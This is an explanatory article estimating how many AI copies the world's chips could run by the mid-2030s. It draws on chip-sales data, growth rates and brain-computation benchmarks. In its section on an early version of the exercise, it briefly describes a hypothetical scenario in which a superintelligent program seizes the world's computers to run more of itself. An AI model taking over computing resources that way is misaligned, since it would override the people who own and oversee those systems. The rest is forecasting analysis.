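# How many AI instances the world's chips could run by the mid-2030s, and what an AI-driven industrial explosion would change

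## What is being counted, and how the estimate is built

Companies run artificial intelligence (AI) on AI chips, processors that specialise in the huge volume of parallel arithmetic an AI model needs. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for about half of them, while Google and Amazon design their own. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks computing power and other inputs to AI.)

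A group of these chips can hold one model in memory and run many copies of it at once, each answering a different person or working on a different task. Dividing the computing power of all the world's chips by the computing power one copy uses gives the number of copies that could run at the same time. Forecasters have published many such estimates, which differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because forecasters disagree about chips and models and partly because they count different things under similar names.

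### Why forecasters want the number

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025) argues that a shortage of labour limits economic growth, and that chipmakers can nearly double the supply of AI chips in a year, far faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce and the economy could therefore grow many times faster than they do now. How soon that would matter depends on how many AI workers there are to begin with. The paper estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could already perform, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Even if those 7 million could do everything a person can, they would amount to about a hundredth of the world's working population, too few to drive explosive growth.

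The same 7 million is very large compared with the number of people now doing AI research. The leading AI companies together employ roughly 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's estimate, and not all of them are researchers. A company that set even a small part of its digital workforce to improving AI would have far more researchers than the whole field has now, and better software would let the same chips run more of them. Progress would not necessarily speed up in proportion, though. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, that progress might hit a ceiling even with millions of virtual researchers, because somebody has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

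The count also matters for ethics. Nobody knows whether any AI system, present or future, could have experiences or interests that merit moral concern. If some could, the number running would affect how much is at stake. For this purpose, the number of instances is probably a better measure than the amount of work they do, since a copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person still seems to be one possible subject of concern. Some philosophers would dispute this, arguing that faster thought might mean more experience per hour or that identical copies should not count separately.

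### Instances and workers

Most of the AI systems considered here are language models, which read and write text in units called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Developers first train a model, which takes months and an enormous amount of computation, and then run it, which is called inference. An AI instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own task with its own context, meaning the text and data available to it at that moment. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI needed to do as much in a day as one full-time person, on tasks that AI can perform.

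The number of instances differs from the number of workers when a copy of a model works faster or slower than a person, or for longer hours. If one copy reviews contracts at ten times a lawyer's speed for the same eight hours a day, it is one instance but counts as about ten workers. If it runs around the clock, it works three shifts a day and counts as about thirty workers, but it is still one instance. Ten copies that each work at a tenth of human speed, for the same hours as a person, are ten instances but count as one worker.

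Operators have some choice in the matter, because a given set of chips can serve many slow copies or a smaller number of fast ones. A forecast therefore has to give the speed along with the number of copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supporting study for a scenario of rapid AI progress, does so: it projects that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could deploy about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. That makes 1 million instances and, on equal hours, some 50 million workers. (The copies in that scenario are also superintelligent, so a comparison with ordinary workers would understate what they could do.)

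Estimates use different figures for human speed. AI 2027 projects that each copy will produce 500 words per second, 50 times its figure of 10 words per second for human thought. Denain, Ho and Sevilla used 380 words per minute, a little over 6 per second, which would make the same copy nearly 80 times as fast as a human. At their rate, a person would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. They divided an estimate of the daily output of OpenAI's GPT-5, around 19 trillion tokens, by this figure and got the equivalent of 80 million workers.

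But a token from a model may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought. A second conversion therefore uses software tasks that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had timed people doing. GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. That makes 800,000 to 8 million tokens over a working day, so the same 19 trillion tokens yield between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. The two conversions differ by a factor of between 3 and 33, even though they assume the same tokens and chips. The figure of 7 million blends the two methods.

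### Units for the hardware

Engineers measure a chip's computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The speed depends on the precision of those numbers, meaning how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses to store each one. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the speed. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, according to Epoch AI, so a FLOP/s figure without a stated precision can mislead readers about a chip's speed by several times.

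Analysts usually express computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* database converts other chips to H100e by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose 8-bit precision because developers now use it widely for both inference and training. For chips that don't support it, Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance instead (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

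The chip stock is all the AI chips installed and still working at a given date, usually measured in H100e. Nobody observes that quantity directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Its count includes delivered chips that are not yet installed and chips that owners have since retired. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate of growth old chips are a small part of the total, so including retired chips makes little difference for now. A projection to 2035 has to allow for them, because they become a larger fraction of the total if growth slows.

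### The identity

With these terms in place, the estimate is one line of arithmetic:

**instances = chip stock × share used for running AI × utilisation ÷ computing power per instance**

The share is the fraction of the stock that does inference rather than training new models, running experiments or anything else. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Computing power per instance is the number of operations per second that one copy performs while it works. For a language model, this is the number of operations per token times the number of tokens per second.

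Take some round numbers, all invented apart from the speed of the H100. The world has 10 million H100e, which at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each makes a peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Owners devote half of it to running AI, leaving 10²². The chips achieve a fifth of their peak, which leaves 2 × 10²¹. If one instance needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, then

2 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million instances. To turn these into workers, multiply by speed and by hours. If each copy works at five times human speed, and for 24 hours where a person works eight, it does the work of 15 people, and the 20 million instances make 300 million workers.

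Doubling the stock doubles the estimate, and so does halving what one instance needs. Errors in the inputs also multiply. For OpenAI in 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla put utilisation between 5% and 30%, and the computation GPT-5 needs per token between 100 billion and 600 billion operations. Each range spans a factor of six, so together they can change the estimate by a factor of 36, not including uncertainty about the number of chips.

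The share of computing power used for inference depends on what owners decide. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e in 2025 and used around 44% of it, some 480,000 H100e, for inference. That split could change within weeks if the company stopped training and used all its chips to run models. One company's split also can't establish the global share, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Setting the share to 100% gives the maximum number of instances the chips could run. Estimating how many are likely to run requires guessing at budgets and demand.

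Utilisation is low mainly because a chip's speed is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. To write each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the running context from memory, and when the context is long, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting. Chip designers have been working to reduce these delays, so peak FLOP/s has become a poorer guide to how much AI a chip can run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. On that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. In the identity, that gap would appear as a rise in utilisation of nearly 80%, which a forecast with fixed utilisation would have missed.

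Utilisation can also be counted twice by mistake. Some authors measure what an instance needs by the number of operations it performs, and others by the amount of chip capacity it ties up, including idle time. The second measure already accounts for utilisation, so applying it again makes the estimated number of instances too small, by a factor of five at 20% utilisation.

### An early version of the exercise

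People were doing this division before general-purpose AI existed. In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Grace (2016) took an old scenario in which a newly superintelligent program seizes the world's computers to run more of itself, and asked how much it would gain. She estimated that all the world's computers had a combined capacity of between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. For the computing power each AI would need, she used the human brain as a guide. She reasoned that brains are the only existing hardware that produces human intelligence, so AI of about the same efficiency was at least possible.

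Estimates of the brain's computing power ran from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. At the median, the world's hardware was equivalent to about a hundred or a thousand extra brains. The lowest brain estimate and the highest hardware estimate give 50 million, hence Grace's upper limit of under a hundred million, or about 1% of the human population. At the highest brain estimate, all the computers on Earth together would not have matched one brain. She compared the median case to a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, which is a large company's research effort and well short of a takeover. Most of her projections assumed that hardware would grow by 25% a year. In those she found most plausible, the number of brains was still below the world's population fifty years later, though she told readers not to trust projections that far out.

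In terms of the identity, Grace set both the share and the utilisation to 100%. Her unit, a simulated brain running at a brain's own pace, is both one instance and one worker, so her estimate didn't need to distinguish them. Forecasters still use the brain as a yardstick, but they can now also measure running models, and the two methods give different results. Denain, Ho and Sevilla got around 100,000 workers when they divided OpenAI's 2025 computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, but 7 million when they based the estimate on tokens.

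Grace treated hardware growth as a trend that continues independently of what the AI does. An industrial explosion is self-reinforcing growth of physical production, in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots, and it would break that assumption. In the identity, it would increase the chip stock by multiplying the fabs (factories that make semiconductor chips) and the power plants and data centres needed to run the chips.

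## World computing capacity from the 1970s to 2026

Computing capacity has grown much faster than the 25% a year that Grace mostly assumed. Researchers' estimates put growth at nearly 60% a year over the last half-century for computers of every kind, and at well over 100% a year since 2022 for AI chips. Over ten years, growth of 25% a year multiplies capacity by about 9, 60% by about 110, and 150% (a factor of 2.5 a year) by almost 10,000. A forecast for 2035 therefore depends heavily on which rate the forecaster assumes will continue, and on what that rate measures.

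### Computers of every kind

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the research institute of the consulting firm BCG, estimates the combined speed of the world's computers by multiplying the average speed of each type of device by the number of those devices. The 1971 total covers mainframes and minicomputers, the room-sized and cabinet-sized machines that companies and laboratories used. The 2023 total covers PCs, mobile devices and servers. Steady growth from the first total to the second would be approximately 60% a year, which means a doubling every 18 months and a rise of about 40 billion times over the 52 years.

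The growth rate is calculated from totals for only two dates, but they are far enough apart that a tenfold error in either total would only move the rate to about 53% or 67%. The totals are certainly rough, because Azhar and colleagues measured speed in floating-point operations or in instructions, depending on the device, and an instruction on a 1971 mainframe did not do the same work as one on a modern phone. Two dates also can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down in between.

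In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Martin Hilbert and Priscila López filled in part of that gap with a more detailed inventory of devices covering 1986 to 2007. They found that the capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 58% a year and reached 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. The agreement with the later figure is only partly reassuring, because both teams multiplied the number of devices by their speeds and could have made similar mistakes.

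Their inventory also shows how quickly the mix of machines changed. In 1986 pocket calculators held 41% of the world's general-purpose computing capacity, PCs 33%, and servers and mainframes 17%. By 2007 PCs held about two thirds and video game consoles a quarter, while servers and mainframes had fallen to 3%. Phones held about 6% in 2007 and have since spread to most of the world's adults.

AI chips are the latest change in the mix of computing hardware. They descend from video game graphics processors and have sold in large numbers for only a few years. By the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e had been sold, with a total capacity of 4 × 10²² operations per second at 8-bit precision. Assuming that halving precision doubles speed, that is about 10²² at 32 bits. Grace estimated the capacity of all the world's hardware in 2016 at between 2 × 10²⁰ and 1.5 × 10²¹, so the AI chips alone have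 about 7 to 50 times the capacity of all the world's computers combined in 2016.

How the total capacity of AI chips compares with that of today's PCs and phones is much less certain. Growth of 25% a year would have taken Grace's range to between 1.5 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² by 2025, and AI chips would hold about half of the world's capacity or more. Growth of 60% a year would have taken it to between 1.4 × 10²² and 10²³, and AI chips could hold as little as a tenth.

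Ordinary computers could run fewer AI instances than their total speed suggests. The largest models need the memory of many chips with fast links between them, which phones scattered around the world can't provide. Azhar and colleagues expected more inference to move to laptops and phones, but with smaller models.

### Cheaper computing and more spending

Computing capacity can grow because people spend more on hardware or because each dollar buys more computing power. These two effects multiply, so if spending grows by 10% and computing power per dollar by 50%, new capacity grows by 65%.

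Most of the long-run growth in computing capacity came from better hardware, which lowered the price of computing, rather than from higher spending. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing power per dollar, after inflation, grew by an average of 55% a year between 1940 and 2001. Hilbert and López found that capacity grew by 58% a year, which would leave only about 2% a year for growth in spending, but that remainder is unreliable because the two estimates cover different periods. Azhar and colleagues pointed instead to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, which is 41% a year. On that basis, the growing number of machines would account for about 13% a year.

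Since 2022, higher spending has contributed more to the growth of AI computing capacity than better chips have. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Meanwhile, the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that own the largest data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Together, these rates imply that new capacity has grown about 2.2-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar improvement in cost-effectiveness using data on large installations, which covers between 10% and 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year and their hardware cost 1.9-fold, which implies about 30% more computing power per dollar each year.

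That factor of 2.5 can also be split into a 1.6-fold yearly increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold yearly increase in speed per chip. Speed per chip grows faster than speed per dollar because the faster chips also cost more. In 2019 few systems had more than 10,000 chips. By 2024 xAI had built Colossus, with 200,000 chips.

Price-performance improves in jumps, when a new generation of chips comes out. The average prices in Epoch AI's sales table make this visible for Nvidia:

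| Chip | First shipped | Price | Speed (H100e) | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| B200 | late 2024 | $37,000 | 2.5 | $14,600 |
| B300 | mid-2025 | $43,000 | 2.5 | $17,000 |

In 2025 Nvidia's customers switched from the H100 to the B200 and B300, which Nvidia calls the Blackwell generation. Each dollar then bought 1.5 to 1.7 times as much computing power as before. Spending also rose 70%, and together the two increases imply that new capacity grew 2.5 to 2.9 times that year. You's estimate of the growth is 2.7 times. A forecaster who treats 2025 as typical assumes that such a switch happens every year.

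Buyers pay for more than arithmetic speed. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit operations but costs $6,000 more, mostly for extra memory. It therefore costs more per H100e, although it can run large models faster.

Prices also depend on who sells the chip. Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, which has 0.93 times the 8-bit performance of an H100, so it pays about $4,400 per H100e. The TPU is simpler than Nvidia's chips and designed for low cost, but part of the price difference is profit. Epoch AI estimates that gross margins are about 75% for Nvidia and about 60% for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs. If buyers move from Nvidia's chips to cheaper in-house ones, the world gets a one-time increase in computing power per dollar without any engineering progress.

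### How Epoch AI infers the number of chips

Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from company accounts, dividing revenue by price wherever it can. Its *Methodology* sets out the steps for each company, and these steps differ a good deal in reliability.

Nvidia publishes its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter. For the financial year that ended in January 2025, it was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this came from hardware. It splits the hardware revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate how many were sold. It estimates the prices from press reports and analysts, and puts the H100 and the closely related H200 at $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024.

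Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips, both excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because each Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, the Blackwell undercount outweighs the Hopper overcount, and the model's total for Nvidia was probably too low by somewhat under a million H100e. That is a fairly small error against a world total of 16 million or more at the time.

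Epoch AI's estimate of Google's TPU numbers starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that 65% to 70% of such revenue comes from custom processors. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending just under $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. To convert this into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make (the silicon, the memory and the packaging that joins them) and adds Broadcom's margin to get the price. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI bases the split between TPU generations on conversations with experts, and this is the least certain step.

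The largest known error in these estimates was for Amazon's chips. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on satellite images of two data-centre sites, public statements and guesses about the share of all Trainium2 chips at those sites. A month later Amazon announced that the number was 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times the announced figure. Because a Trainium2 is only about two thirds as fast as an H100, the error came to about 750,000 H100e, or around 4% of the world total. The same percentage error for Nvidia would have been far more serious, but Nvidia's accounts make such an error much less likely.

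Most of the 90% confidence intervals for particular chips span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI. If the errors are independent, the total should be more certain than its parts, because overestimates and underestimates will partly cancel. Errors in the same direction, such as price estimates that are all slightly too high, would not cancel.

### From 4 million to 20 million

Epoch AI's earlier count covered only Nvidia chips and came to about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024. Its first count for all the main makers, in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, came to more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the count was released on 8 January 2026 and that the chips would together need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. You (May 2026) estimates that roughly 20 million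 H100e had been sold by the end of 2025.

The earlier figures are incomplete, so they overstate how fast the stock grew. The 4 million left out Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which makes the stock appear to have nearly quadrupled in a year. The January release relied on company accounts that stopped in the autumn of 2025, so it missed much of the last quarter. This makes the stock appear to have grown by a third in the next four months. Adding up the medians in Epoch AI's quarterly table gives a more consistent series. The row for 2025 uses You's later and more complete figures.

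| Year | Sold in the year (million H100e) | Growth on the year before | Total sold since the start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 4.6× | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 4.1× | 6.9 |
| 2025 | about 14 | 2.7× | about 20 |

By this count, the stock from all makers was nearly 7 million at the end of 2024, of which Nvidia had sold about 4.7 million.

Chips start running some time after they are sold. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the chips reach the data centre, for instance when it sells them to a company that builds servers. You's estimate of the number of chips in operation is therefore the number that had been sold one or two quarters earlier. With a lag of one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running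 at the end of 2025, and with two quarters about 12 million.

Sales in 2026 were much larger again. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter at 2 million H100e, up from about 800,000 a year earlier and more than all makers together sold in the last quarter of 2024. If total sales were 2.5 times those of the year before, the growth rate Epoch AI published in October 2026, the first three quarters of 2026 added about 23 million H100e and brought the total sold by the end of September to a little over 40 million. Allowing for the same lags, between 26 and 34 million of those would have been running. These totals are extrapolations, and Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, could have shifted sales between quarters.

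### Why Epoch AI's growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published three growth rates for AI computing power (2.3, 3.3 and 2.5 times a year), which differ because they measure different things.

The rate of 2.3 describes only the stock of Nvidia chips. It covers the period since 2019, and companies were buying far fewer AI chips before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

The growth rate of 3.3 times per year covers all the main chip makers since 2022. Epoch AI describes it as growth in available capacity, but fitted the trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1, equivalent to a doubling every six to eight months. The rush for chips that followed ChatGPT falls within this period and raises the average.

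Quarterly sales have also grown at the rate of 2.5, but only since the start of 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, at roughly 6 times. It also found some evidence of a further slowdown after 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by July 2026, so the slowdown may only reflect a lull before they arrive.

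The difference between stock and sales needs a little arithmetic. The stock at the end of a year is the stock at the start plus what the makers added, so

**growth factor of the stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year).**

At the end of 2024 the stock was 6.9 million H100e. Additions in 2025 were about 14 million, so the stock grew by a factor of 1 + 14 ÷ 6.9, or about 3, while additions grew 2.7-fold. If additions grew 2.5-fold in 2026, they would reach 35 million, and the stock would rise from 20 million to 55 million, a factor of 2.75. If additions grew 2.5-fold again the year after, the stock would grow 2.6-fold. If additions keep growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of the stock approaches that rate. After sales growth slows, the stock grows faster than sales for a few years, and after a burst in sales it takes a while to catch up. If additions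 stopped growing, the stock would still rise by the same amount each year until old chips were being retired in large numbers.

Wider coverage probably accounts for part of the rate of 3.3. Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their sales enter the totals all at once. Epoch AI considers the effect on the trend minimal because makers without earlier data accounted for less than 10% of production at that point. In its quarterly table, however, they made up about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Part of that share is the Trainium2 overestimate, but AMD and Huawei alone come to more than 10%. Nvidia and Google, the two companies with data for both years, sold 3.1 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2023, compared with 4.1 times for the whole table. The rate of 2.5 is the better guide to recent growth for a forecast that starts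 in 2026, because it is measured from when the wider coverage began and leaves out the 2023 surge.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's count includes some retired chips, but they make up very little of the total. Its analysts think a chip typically lasts three to six years. If every chip failed after three, the 0.3 million H100e sold in 2022, about 1.5% of the total, would have been gone by the end of 2025. The table omits chips from before 2022, which would have made up a similarly small share.

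Epoch AI's dataset also leaves out some chips, which makes its total too low. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon, but not Meta, which buys custom processors according to Epoch AI's tally of Broadcom's customers. It excludes Nvidia's gaming cards, which some people use for AI work, and Amazon's newest chip, Trainium3, which had just gone on sale at the end of 2025.

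China is the most uncertain part of the count. Huawei doesn't publish sales of its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI relies on other analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000. The US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000, though it may have been counting only chips that China had made without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's table uses 800,000. An Ascend chip is on average about two thirds as powerful as an H100, so using 200,000 instead would lower the world total by roughly 400,000 H100e, or 2%. The disagreement would matter much more in an estimate of how many AI instances China could run on its own chips. Smuggling, which Epoch AI has looked for in trade data, moves chips between countries but doesn't change the world total.

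Tracking data centres provides a check on estimates of chip sales. Epoch AI also tracks data centres using satellite images and building permits, and its *AI data centers* reports that the database had reached 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. That share depends on an estimate of the world total, so it can't confirm the total. The sales figures would have to be wrong if the tracked sites held more chips than makers had apparently sold, but 44% is well below that point. The database can't show whether the other 56% is in smaller data centres, still in warehouses, or partly an overestimate.

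### What the long-run average can tell a forecaster

World computing capacity kept growing by about 60% a year as mainframes gave way to PCs and PCs to phones, so anyone who predicts that growth will soon stop has to explain why this decade should differ from the previous five. Errors in the data would also change the average little, as the arithmetic on the 1971 and 2023 totals showed. Forecasts based on the average are less precise, because a small error in the rate compounds. Over ten years, growth of 53% a year multiplies capacity by 70, while 67% a year multiplies it by 169.

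The half-century trend in computing capacity is limited as a guide to AI chips because it reflects a different mix of causes. For most of that period, capacity grew because computing became cheaper. AI chips have been growing mainly because companies spend more on them every year, and spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. You estimates that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it grew by 70% a year, it would reach about 5% of today's world output in three years and 14% in five. Unless AI itself speeds up economic growth, the growth of AI chips has to slow well before 2035, so the growth of 2.5 times a year since 2024 is a poor guide to the whole decade.

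Growth of 60% a year is not an especially cautious assumption for the years after that slowdown. If AI chips keep improving by 30% a year per dollar, capacity additions can grow by 60% a year only if spending also rises by about 23% a year, or eightfold over ten years. If spending only kept pace with the world economy, additions would grow by about 35% a year. The total stock would grow faster than that for a time, because the large additions of the mid-2020s would still be accumulating.

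The long-run average might still be right for AI chips if their price-performance again improved by 55% a year, the rate Nordhaus measured. That would need faster progress in chip design and manufacturing than the industry has managed recently, or chips so specialised for AI that they gain speed in other ways. A fifty-year average can't show whether this will happen. People designed the chips and built the fabs throughout that period, so the average also doesn't show how fast capacity could grow if AI did that work.

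## How much computing power one AI instance needs

Published estimates of the computing power one AI instance needs range from about 10¹² FLOP/s to more than 10¹⁶, a factor of over ten thousand. Forecasters disagree far less about the number of chips sold so far, for which estimates differ by tens of percent.

Estimates based on the human brain rely on unsettled neuroscience. Figures from language models that companies already run are more solid, but those models can't yet do all of a professional's work.

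### The brain as a benchmark

Forecasters most often use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as their estimate of the brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

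Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that follows the signals between brain cells. A neuron sends out electrical pulses, called spikes, which reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith took the average neuron to spike between 0.1 and 1 times a second, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. One study he relied on calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. These figures give

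10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second.

In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. A computer can represent that with one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

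In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought learning probably fits within the same range, although he was less sure of it. He expected the brain's other signalling processes to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise. The figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Many earlier estimates were higher because they assumed that neurons fire around 100 times a second.

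Other methods give much less precise answers. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling that up by mass, number of neurons or energy use gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed. Neural networks that predict its output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Together, the two versions of this method span eight orders of magnitude, and Carlsmith gave them little weight.

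Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 2 × 10²² bits a second. This is an upper limit, and more exact estimates based on energy are unreliable. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg remarks that assuming a speed for the brain and then calculating the energy it would need "will give you any answer you want".

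Some later forecasters chose higher figures. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The range is wide, he says, because there is no agreement on whether to count only the spikes that cross synapses or also the processing inside neurons and the slower chemical signals. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure and raises it because the brain is so efficient. The result is 10²⁴ FLOP a year, about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, for the tasks hardest to automate, with an uncertainty of two orders of magnitude in each direction.

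There is also a case for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Neurons are noisy and redundant, so a model may not need to represent every one of them. Engineers can also start from scratch, whereas evolution could only modify existing brains. Carlsmith found such arguments for lower figures more convincing than the arguments for higher ones. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, adds that much of the brain controls the body or processes the senses, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. He puts the "cognitive brain" at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Excluding bodily control and sensory processing is less convincing for an AI that has to read screens or control a robot, since it would need some of those abilities.

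These estimates all give an amount of computing power that would be enough, which may be well above the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks can make a bridge but not whether half as many would do. He also assumes that the computer never waits for data. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so on paper one chip matches one brain. At the 5% to 30% utilisation that Denain, Ho and Sevilla assumed for OpenAI, matching one brain would take 3 to 20 chips.

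Simulating a brain in biological detail would take far more computing power. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the requirement at different levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for the behaviour of single molecules. Most people at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. The lower figure equals about 1,000 H100s, and the upper one 10 billion, or 500 times as many as makers had sold by the end of 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's upper estimate for simulating an individual's personality, 10¹⁹, equals 10,000 H100s. These estimates would apply if developers built AI by copying brains. Language models don't copy brains, so a forecast of how many of them the chips could run shouldn't use brain-emulation figures. The median of 10¹⁸ that Grace used in 2016 equals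 the low end of the workshop's range.

### Counting operations per token

A language model's size is its number of parameters. To produce a token, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, a design called mixture of experts, so only the active parameters count. This gives a simple rule:

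**FLOP/s per instance = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.**

Shiller applies the rule to two Meta models running at 100 tokens a second and lists the results beside the brain figures. The last column of the table below shows how many copies 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run if none of it were wasted.

| Benchmark | FLOP/s | Copies per 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| "Cognitive" brain | 10¹⁴ | 10 |
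| Llama-3 405B, as printed | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 |
| Llama-3 405B, recalculated | 8 × 10¹³ | 12 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10¹² | 710 |

The printed figure for Llama-3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, is ten times too high. Shiller's rule gives 2 × 405 billion × 100 = 8.1 × 10¹³. The error makes the model look almost as demanding as a human brain, when the corrected figure is about a twelfth of the brain's. Shiller's main projections from computing power use Llama-2 7B, so the error doesn't affect them.

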